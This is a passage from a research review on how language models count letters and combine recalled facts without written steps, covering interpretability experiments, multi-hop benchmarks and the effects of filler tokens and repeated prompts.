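gap = probability of the answer given − probability of the right count.

The paper treated a widening gap as a sign of suppression. In Qwen2.5 (3B), the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, 1, by about 30 percentage points. The paper attributes about 9 points of suppression to attention in the final layer, 8 to that layer's feed-forward part and 4 to the feed-forward part of the layer before. In Llama 3.2 (3B), the final feed-forward part contributed about 7.5 points, nearly all the suppression. The results varied widely between prompts.

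However, the choice of prompts guarantees part of this result. On a prompt that the model got wrong, the final gap must be positive, because the model chose the answer with the highest probability. If the early layers give almost no probability to any digit, the gap must appear in a later layer, even in a model that guesses at random.

The gap can also widen while the right count becomes more probable. Suppose a model gives 5% probability to "1" and 4% to the correct "2" before the final layer, then 45% and 30% after it. The gap has grown from 1 to 15 points, even though the final layer has made the right answer much more likely. Better evidence of suppression would be that the right count often ranked above the other two at an earlier layer and then fell behind, but the published curves show only the gap.

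A wrong answer also does not mean that the last layers erased the count. Qwen's scores for 1, 2 and 3 might still reflect the count despite a strong preference for 1, much like the scores of the model that always answered "yes" to logic questions.

Datta and colleagues also patched hidden states from one prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", into a run on another, such as "The number of a's in ada is". They measured the effect as

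restoration = (*D*ₚ − *D*₂) / (*D*₁ − *D*₂),

where *D* is the score for the first prompt's right count minus the average score of its two main rivals. *D*₁ comes from the first prompt, *D*₂ from the second and *D*ₚ from the second after patching. A value of 1 means that patching fully restores the preference for the right count, and a negative value means that it makes the preference weaker.

No single part of the attention mechanism carried the count to the end of the prompt. Many attention heads (the separate units that copy information between positions) each had a small positive effect, mostly below 5%. One late head in Qwen2.5 (3B) had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as further evidence of suppression. They say this head is in the final layer but label it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

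This experiment used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the first prompt. It therefore shows that a head can work against the right count in these cases, but it does not show that the head causes the wrong answers in other cases.

A different explanation is that the model never converts the count into a form that its output step can use. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) found that the direction encoding a count in Qwen3 (8B) is almost at right angles to the weights that produce the digit tokens. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also almost at right angles.

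Garcia retrained only the output weights for the digits 1 to 9 on a task about counting animals in a passage. This raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but the retrained model scored 0% when it could write freely. Training that made small changes to the attention weights, and that also covered letter counting and addition, raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%. The original model therefore had trouble moving the count to the output as well as converting it to a digit. But the training may also have taught the model to count better, so the result doesn't prove that the original model had a usable count.

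### Removing a late component

If a late component overrides the right count, removing that component should improve the answers. Datta and colleagues did not remove or retrain any component, and they list the lack of a tested fix as a limitation. In the closest experiment, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list made up only of that word.

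For ten apples, Llama 3.2 (1B) answered 8 and Llama 3.2 (3B) answered 14. Probes predicted the right number almost perfectly in nearly every layer. Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace each wrong answer to a feed-forward part about nine tenths of the way through the network.

Removing that part from the 1B model did not correct any answers. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, its answer for twelve changed from 8 to 16, and its answer for eight changed from a correct 8 to 7. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the part's output with its average output for lists of different words. This moved the scores towards the right count at every length tested. The model then answered correctly for nine and eleven apples, but gave 11 for ten and 13 for twelve.

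The late part therefore helps cause the errors, at least in the larger model, but it did not clearly override a correct count. Just before the late part, the logit lens showed "12" in the 1B model for every tested list of eight to fifteen apples. In the 3B model it showed "10" for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples. The probes may also have detected something simpler than a count, such as the length of the list, which always increases with the number of apples.

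Changing the format worked better than removal. When Venkatesh separated the words with commas, the 3B model counted ten apples correctly, but the 1B model still answered 8. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that model families with different training give different wrong numbers for the same list, so a repair that works in one family may not work in another.

### How newer models do

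Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger models and describe the suppression as structural. But their models date from 2024 and had at most 9 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published the same balanced test for the strongest models of late 2026.

The closest recent figures come from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on counting the total number of characters in a word or random string. With four solved examples and reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Counting all the characters differs from counting one letter, but the improvement with size suggests that weak letter skills are not a fixed property of these models.

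How the text divides into tokens still affected accuracy. Without examples or reasoning, the tested models were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token but only 46.2% of those with six or more. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain part of the difference.

Reports about chatbots are harder to interpret because a correct answer to a famous question may be memorised. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the leading models of November 2025 could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but still made errors on slight variations of the question. It also presents signs that developers had trained models on that exact question. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now answer the "strawberry" question, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users were getting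 wrong answers for "cranberry".

Writing out the letters normally removes most of the difficulty, but a model can still miscount them. In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) described a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's. It then spelled the word correctly, with all four, and repeated that there were three. According to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model, not GPT-6.

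## Combining stored facts in a single pass

Adding seven to "half a dozen" in the first word of an answer is one case of using a recalled fact in the same pass that retrieves it. Researchers can study this most cleanly with invented people and facts, because they know exactly what the model was trained on. In such experiments, models often recall two facts almost perfectly but can't combine them without writing out intermediate steps. The best-supported explanation is that an ordinary transformer needs the second fact in its upper layers, and learns to store it there only if its training texts use that fact as a second step.

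### Using a single recalled fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated five short biographies of each, with varied wording and sentence order. Every biography gave six attributes, including the person's birth date and college major. A 12-layer model trained only on these texts could then learn to give almost every birth date and 98% of the majors when asked.

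Allen-Zhu and Li next trained the model on questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" about up to half of the people, and tested it on the other half. The model's training included the test group's biographies but no such questions about them. Other questions compared two people's majors by "luckiness", an arbitrary score from 0 to 99 assigned to each of the 100 majors.

In half of the training examples, the answer began with the recalled attribute, such as "October". A special marker indicated which kind of answer to give, so the last two columns of the table are for the same model.

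| Question | People in training | Guessing | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 2,500 | 50.0% | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than someone else? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckier major than someone else? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
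| How much luckier? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

When the model wrote first, its errors came mostly from recall. If it recalls the month with probability *h* and otherwise guesses, its expected accuracy on even months is

*h* + (1 − *h*) / 2.

With 10,000 people in training, *h* was 91.0%, which gives 95.5%, close to the actual 94.2%.

With 50,000 people, the model wrote the right majors 99.5% of the time and ranked them almost perfectly once they were in the text. Since it could do both steps, the 45-point difference in accuracy between answering with and without writing the majors first is close to a true conditional gap. For even months, the gap was only 2 points. A small model can therefore learn to use a recalled fact immediately, but it needed tens of thousands of examples to learn to sort just 12 months into even and odd. For majors, accuracy was barely better than guessing even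 with 2.5 million examples and a larger model.

Putting a row of dots before the answer made no noticeable difference, so extra positions alone were not enough. Training with written attributes also did little for immediate answers, raising accuracy on majors from 53.9% to 55.0% with 50,000 people.

The small model had previously been trained only on biographies, so it had no other practice at ordering months or doing arithmetic. GPT-4 did have such practice, but in 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in it. It could give the birth dates of 99% of the celebrities in their test, but when asked which of two people born between 1900 and 1950 was older, it was right only 71.1% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time. Yet it could immediately answer whether the sum of two small numbers given in a question was even, so its difficulty was with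 values it first had to recall.

### When the bridge forms

A two-hop question requires a second lookup instead of a comparison. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced both lookups in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied questions that the models answered correctly and questions that they got wrong even though they answered each part correctly on its own.

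To see what a hidden state represented, researchers inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe the inserted state. When the state came from the last word of the first phrase, such as "Imagine", the model named the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly with states from early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question. Information passed between the two positions mainly in the middle layers, so the models seem to have done the lookups one after the other.

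The second lookup may then happen in layers that lack the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and continues the pass from there, so the state goes through some layers twice. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first appeared and the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected.

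| Model | Layers | Bridge layer, right answers | Bridge layer, wrong answers | Repaired at end of first phrase | Repaired at end of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
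| Pythia (12B) | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

An answer counted as repaired if back-patching between any pair of layers corrected it, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. The shares of repaired answers are therefore upper limits for any fixed pair. Some repairs may also have come from disturbing the model rather than from repeating the lookup. Back-patching states from unrelated questions would help estimate how many.

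The bridge layers only modestly support the idea that the bridge comes too late. When the answer was wrong, the bridge appeared three layers later in Llama 3 (8B) than when the answer was right, but slightly earlier in two of the six models. Even for wrong answers, more than 60% of the layers came after the bridge on average, although it may have appeared much later for individual questions.

Some failures happened after both lookups. In 33 to 65% of the wrong cases, the right answer could also be decoded from some layer at the last word of the question, but the model wrote something else. (The decoding method gave every state many chances to produce the right name, so these shares may be generous.)

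### Right answers without a bridge

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without finding the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might produce the right answer, the United States, just because many texts mention the actress and the country together. The researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to such shortcuts.

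Biran and colleagues had tried to exclude shortcuts by dropping questions that a model could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang and colleagues also searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They tested 41 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the remaining 7,232 questions.

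Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of bridge. Among questions whose separate facts they knew, the best models correctly answered more than 80% when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They correctly answered only about 6% when it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. With written reasoning, accuracy was much higher and varied less with the kind of bridge.

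The figure for countries comes from at most 166 questions, compared with 6,975 for years. The difference is still too large to be chance, but it does not establish that numbers work poorly as the link between two facts. The second facts also differ, since far more texts connect a country with its anthem than a year with its Nobel laureate.

### Two invented facts

If the facts are invented, a model cannot have picked up the combined answer in earlier training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four existing models, including Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts in each pair appeared in separate training texts. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with both immediate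 and written-out answers. They used the other 243 pairs as the test.

All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. In the two open models, the right city was not noticeably more probable than a city taken at random from another test question.

Balesni and colleagues then trained Llama 3 to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, so that they would be in the right order, but its immediate answers stayed close to chance. This result is not conclusive, because the training also weakened the model's recall. However, if the order of storage were the only obstacle, the model should have reached about 50% accuracy without this training, since facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time. Rewarding the model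 for representing the bridge at layer 10 did not help either.

But the models could combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say immediately who created Kevin's favourite programming language. So the models can take two steps in one pass in some cases, even though they failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents.

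A likely reason for the difference is that the models had been trained on the real fact in many more contexts. They had learned where Hay was born only from direct questions about Hay, whereas ordinary text may well describe Python without naming it and then mention its creator. Two experiments from 2026 varied this kind of exposure directly.

### What models learn from combined facts

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) again used biographies of 100,000 invented people, but gave each person a friend and an enemy. A small GPT-2 model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

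They then added combined facts about one group of people to the training texts, in nine mixtures. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to 76% for people in this group who did not appear in the later question training. For people outside the group, it stayed at 1 to 2% with every mixture. In the best case, the model still answered 82% of the single-fact questions about them correctly, so forgetting explains little of the failure.

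Texts that named the intermediate person did not help by themselves (2% accuracy), while texts that left the name out raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training a model to write out the first step does not teach it to do that step without writing it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that a model's ability to combine two facts depends most on whether training has used the second fact in combinations. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 combinations. The combinations used only 95% of the facts, and the model learned the rest only as single facts. The last column of the table shows a looped transformer, a modified model that applies the same four layers twice.

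| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in combinations | used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| learned alone | used in combinations | improves late in training | 97% |
| used in combinations | learned alone | near chance | 97% |
| learned alone | learned alone | near chance | 84% |

The second row corresponds to Kevin and Python, and the last row to Russ and Hay.

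Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the ordinary model. Its lower layers formed the bridge correctly by layer 5. For a single fact, those layers had already found the answer by then, and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output word. A single linear transformation could reproduce almost everything that happened between layer 5 and the end. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, from Hay to Showing. They had learned to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step in the training combinations.

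To test this explanation, they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had failed, although the extra training contained no combinations of facts.

### Letting both steps use the same facts

A looped model doesn't need a second copy of each fact, because its second pass runs through the same layers that store the facts. Zhang and colleagues' looped model still applied eight layers in total, so extra depth did not cause its improvement. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database, looped models scored 62 to 66% even when neither fact had appeared in a combination during training.

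*DiscoLoop*, a paper from July 2026, reports that plain looped models can still fail to combine facts. It proposes feeding discrete word representations back into the model along with the hidden states, and reports near-perfect accuracy on invented facts with this method.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested why the form of the bridge matters. They trained models on 10,000 facts about two separate groups of entities, but on combinations of facts from only one group. The training data included two combinations for each fact in that group, compared with about seven in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. An ordinary 8-layer model, a plain looped model and the *DiscoLoop* design each correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other group.

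Zhang and Chen then built looped models that turn the bridge into a token embedding, the vector that represents a written word at the input, before the second pass. Two of their three designs answered 98 to 100% of the questions correctly. When the second pass received the bridge as an ordinary hidden state instead, accuracy fell to 3% or less. The first pass had still found the right bridge in at least 99.9% of cases, so the model could not use the bridge in that form. Converting the bridge to a token embedding serves the same purpose as writing "6" after working out half a dozen, but it happens inside the model.

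Those successful models were trained to predict only the answers. Language models are trained to predict every word, and the results were much worse with that kind of training. The more successful of the two designs reached an average peak of 78% accuracy but fell to 49% by the end of training, with final results between 14% and 86% in different runs. It still recalled all the single facts and usually found the right bridge. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the model was failing mostly at the second step.

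In a related version of the training, the decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen stopped training the model to predict the other words in the combined sentences. They don't know how those predictions damage the second lookup. Their models were tiny and all their sentences followed one pattern, so the same decline may not occur in large language models.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

Small models can fail to combine two facts even when the prompt states both and the model doesn't need to have stored either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave models the birth years of three people and three sentences that each linked another person to one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

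The test covered models in 24 configurations with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens of general text. When the prompt stated the year directly, the models were right at least 99% of the time. When they had to get the year through Ann, nearly all scored within five points of the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

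These models had completed only the initial stage of training. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in training, while a model is still learning most of what it knows.

Much larger models do far better with facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. It combined up to six Wikidata facts into questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The memory test included a question only if the model could answer each of its parts separately. The prompt test replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains of facts.

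The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from the prompt with 100% accuracy and three with at least 94%. When recalling the facts from memory, they combined two correctly 37 to 64% of the time, and four or more facts no more than 12% of the time. By the older measure of Press and colleagues, the two-fact results are a compositionality gap of 36 to 63%, in models that were recent in late 2026. The study doesn't compare these results with answers that use written steps, so it doesn't measure a conditional gap.

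The scores from memory may still include some shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that should not be neighbours, but they did not search training texts as Yang and colleagues had done. (Ryan Greenblatt's tests of commercial models use sums of recalled numbers, which are harder to memorise as a whole.)

Some two-step questions remain hard even when the prompt supplies the facts. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of the links in a random network of 50 to 60 labelled points. The models could almost always name a point directly linked to a given one, but named a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right about one time in seven. Each point had about three links on average, so the models had to follow several branches and exclude the direct neighbours, whereas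 each step in the Wikidata chains led to only one answer.

When the prompt stated the Wikidata facts under their real names, accuracy on chains of six was 36 to 71%, compared with 4 to 29% for invented names and 2 to 6% for memory alone. Memory can therefore help a model follow a chain in the prompt, even when the model cannot complete that chain from memory alone.

### Depth, storage and training

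Three causes could explain why a model fails to combine two facts it knows. Too few layers may remain after it finds the entity that links them, those layers may not store the second fact, or training may never have rewarded combining them.

A lack of layers is the weakest explanation for why models fail two-step questions. In Llama 3 (8B), the bridge (the answer to the first step) appeared on average by layer 12 of 32, even when the final answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' looped model succeeded with the same number of processing steps as the ordinary model. Back-patching can't show whether depth is the problem, because it gives the model more layers to work with and also lets the second lookup use facts in the early layers. Depth probably matters more for long chains, since accuracy falls as chains get longer even when the prompt supplies every fact.

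The evidence that facts are stored in the wrong layers is stronger. Looping repaired the failures, and so did training the upper layers on the missing facts. This explanation also fits the finding that models combine facts better from a prompt than from memory, because attention in many layers can look up a fact in the prompt, whereas only the layers that store a fact can recall it. But storing facts at the right depth is not enough. Balesni and colleagues placed the facts in layers in the right order, and their models still didn't combine them. Zhang and Chen's models failed when the bridge arrived as an unconverted hidden state. The upper layers also need the fact in a form that they can find from the model's internal representation of the bridge.

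Training explains why models usually lack a second copy of a fact in their higher layers. An ordinary transformer can look up a single fact entirely in its lower layers, so learning to predict that fact creates no pressure to store it again higher up. Learning to predict text that uses the fact as a second step does create that pressure. Misplaced facts and missing training are therefore largely parts of the same explanation. It accounts for the failure with Russ and Hay, the success with Kevin and Python, and the finding that training on combinations helped only with the people included in that training. It does not cover Allen-Zhu's test with Ann and Bob, where the prompt supplied the facts and the models had probably not yet learned the general procedure.

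The explanation also suggests that "half a dozen plus seven" should be one of the easier cases. Its second step is adding two small numbers, which models are trained to do after many different expressions for a number. The question is therefore more like the one about Kevin and Python than the one about Russ and Hay. A model would be more likely to fail if it had to use the six to look up something obscure, such as the sixth mayor of a small town.

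## Adding recalled numbers without written steps

The strongest models of late 2025 could usually add two recalled numbers in an immediate answer. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 86 to 89% of these sums right. The sums are harder than "half a dozen plus seven" because the model has to recall both numbers. But the same models mostly failed when they had to use the sum to recall another fact.

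### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions. The easier one was whether, by 2026, a model could immediately add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The answer is 92 + 76 = 168. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 + 6 = 82, the atomic number of lead.

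Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked recent models both questions and published the results in January 2026. On the easier question, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right sum in 128 of 128 tries. Two older models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, always got it right if the prompt contained ten solved examples or stated the question five times. On the harder question, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 20% of the time, or 80% with filler tokens, irrelevant text placed between the question and the answer.

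Greenblatt concluded that Gao's forecast was wrong on both counts. It was clearly wrong about the easier question, but only one model could answer the harder one. Greenblatt normally gave Gemini 20 solved examples, which Gao's terms probably didn't allow. However, Greenblatt also found a prompt for this question that worked without examples. In September 2026, Subramani reported in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that one of Gao's markets was still open, at 68%.

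Even 128 right answers to one question are weak evidence of how the models would do on other questions. Gao's wording had also been public for almost three years, so the models might have seen the question and its answer in training.

### From one sum to many

Greenblatt generated many sums, each adding two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or the number of plays that Shakespeare wrote. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt stated the question five times. Gemini 3 Pro got 86.7% right without filler text and 89.0% with it. In a harder set, where the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini.

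Wrong sums can explain only a small part of this fall. If Opus 4.5 still computed about 86% of the sums correctly, and could then name the element as reliably as it can from a written number, it should have got more than 80% right. The comparison isn't exact, because the harder set left out atomic numbers as starting facts. Either the sum forms too late for another lookup, or it forms in a state that the remaining layers can't use to find the element's name. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the models' hidden states, which aren't public.

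Similarly, a model that immediately answers "13" when asked for half a dozen plus seven might still fail to name aluminium, element 13, when asked for the element whose atomic number is half a dozen plus seven.

### Chains of two and three facts

Greenblatt's main test used two-hop questions in which a recalled number links the two facts. One question asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the *n*th US state to join the union, where *n* is the poet Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

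Balesni and colleagues described the earlier evidence on two-hop questions as mixed and hard to interpret, partly because of shortcuts. Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by linking unrelated facts and using questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also left out phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may convert into the name Andrew Johnson in its early layers. A two-hop question containing such a phrase is closer to a one-hop question.

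The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro's immediate answers were right. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

| Question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Two-hop question | 46% | 60% |
| Three-hop question | 18% | 34% |
| Element whose atomic number is a sum | no reliable figure | 36.0% |

Gemini often gave invalid responses to the element questions without filler, so the table has no figure for that case. Older models did much worse on chains. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

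Little of this is due to missing knowledge, as Opus 4.5's results show. It got 99.7% of the single facts right and, with reasoning, 96.8% of the multi-hop questions, with more than 95% at each length. But its immediate answers were worse than those of Opus 4, which got only 31% of two-hop questions right with filler and 17% without. Opus 4.5 therefore had a conditional gap of roughly 64 points or more on two-hop questions, because missing knowledge could account for less than one point.

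The number of sequential steps seems to matter more than the number of facts. A model can recall both parts of a sum at the same time, so it needs only two steps, recall and addition. Using the sum to name an element requires a third step. Gemini's 36% on those questions is close to its 34% on three-hop questions. The Opus scores are also close, at 7.3% for Opus 4.5 on the element questions and 7% for Opus 4 on three-hop questions.

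Greenblatt also tested the models on sums of up to ten recalled numbers. They did better on these than on chains with the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. With six numbers and filler, Gemini came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Its wrong answers tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes left out a number.

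Chains were much easier for Opus 4.5 when the prompt supplied the facts. Greenblatt gave the model a table for each step, such as a list of years and their Nobel laureates, and stated the problem and the tables several times. The model then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It could follow a chain of three steps in one pass, so a lack of layers can't fully explain why it fails when it has to recall the facts. But matching entries in a table may take fewer layers than recalling a fact.

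### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are part of the prompt, so the model still has to begin its answer with the first token it generates. In an earlier study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) measured their effect on two sets of maths problems. One had 3,000 generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, and the other had 907 fairly easy competition problems. After ten solved examples, the prompt either stated the new problem several times or stated it once, followed by numbers counting up from 1.

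Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% of the generated expressions when the prompt stated them once, 55.1% when it stated them twice and 60.4% when it stated them ten times. Stating them 20 or 40 times brought no further improvement. The next table covers more models on a smaller sample of these expressions, so the figures for Opus 4.5 differ slightly.

| Model | Stated once | Stated ten times | Stated once, then a count to 100 |
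|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

The 31.8% for Gemini 3 Pro may not mean that filler made it calculate worse. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and some amounts of filler made Gemini reason much more often.

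The gains on the competition problems were smaller. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.2% to 51.2% when the problem was stated five times, and to 51.0% with a count to 300 as filler. GPT-4.1 rose from 20.2% to 22.4% with five statements and barely changed with filler. Very long filler could also lower accuracy. On the generated expressions, GPT-4.1 fell from 15.8% to 11.0% with a count to 1,000.

Both sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that the extra text helped only with the arithmetic. The later results on chains make this less likely, because the step from Tesla's age to radon involves no calculation.

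### Why a second reading helps

When a model first reads "What is half a dozen plus seven?", its state at "dozen" contains nothing about the addition, because that comes later in the text. If the prompt repeats the question, the model can use the whole first copy when it reaches the second "dozen", and so process "half a dozen" as a number to add. Repeating the question matters more for a long expression, where a later bracket or minus sign can change what the model should do with an early number.

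Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, give the same explanation. They told Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models not to reason, and found that repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly worsened them. When the models could reason, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the request, which may be why a second copy adds little for them. These tests were less strict than Greenblatt's because they did not force the answer to begin with the first token.

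A counting sequence contains no information about the problem, but as filler it gives the model more positions at which to compute, and each of these can draw on the full question. If this is why filler helps, it should help only when it comes after the question, because positions before the question can't receive information from it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this with open models and found that filler before the question brought no improvement.

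Neither method lets a standard transformer carry out more steps in sequence, because a result from a late layer still can't enter an early one. But a model can sometimes replace sequential steps with many parallel ones. For example, people usually find the greatest common divisor of two numbers with Euclid's method, in which each division depends on the one before. A model with enough positions could instead test all possible divisors at once and choose the largest that divides both numbers.

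Similarly, on the element questions, a model could look up the elements for several likely sums at some positions while finishing the addition at others. It would then only have to choose among those elements in the last step. This would explain why Gemini did so much better with filler on the question about Euler and the cube, but no hidden-state evidence from Gemini supports it.

### Why older models gained nothing

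In early experiments, published in 2023, filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and it helped GPT-4 a lot on some tasks and not at all on others. Those models had to write the filler themselves. In Greenblatt's tests, the prompt supplied the filler, and GPT-4 did not benefit.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a model can learn to use filler if it is specifically trained to, though only for a narrow algorithmic task. Greenblatt, however, got the results for Opus 4.5 and Gemini without training the models. Some part of their ordinary training had made the extra positions useful.

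Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model in Greenblatt's tests to show a measurable gain, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems when the prompt repeated them. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability and that the benefit then stays roughly constant. By this estimate, repeats let a model solve problems that take a strong secondary-school student about 1.3 times as long. This figure is rough because Opus 4.5 supplied the solving times.

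Models of similar ability can benefit by different amounts from having a problem repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.5% of the competition problems when each was stated once, and repeats added about 1 point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, started at 20.9% and gained 5 points.

Filler now helps open models too, though less when they add two recalled numbers, the case closest to the half-dozen question. When *Reading Between the Dots* tested such sums, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and a count to 50 raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Opus 4.5 scored much higher, at 85.7%, but on different questions. On two-hop questions about the position of a letter, both kinds of filler raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

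The same study had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, either 25 dots or a count to 25. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, the model wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting. A fixed count can't record an intermediate result, so Kimi gained from writing even though nothing it wrote was about the problem.

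### Preparing results before they are needed

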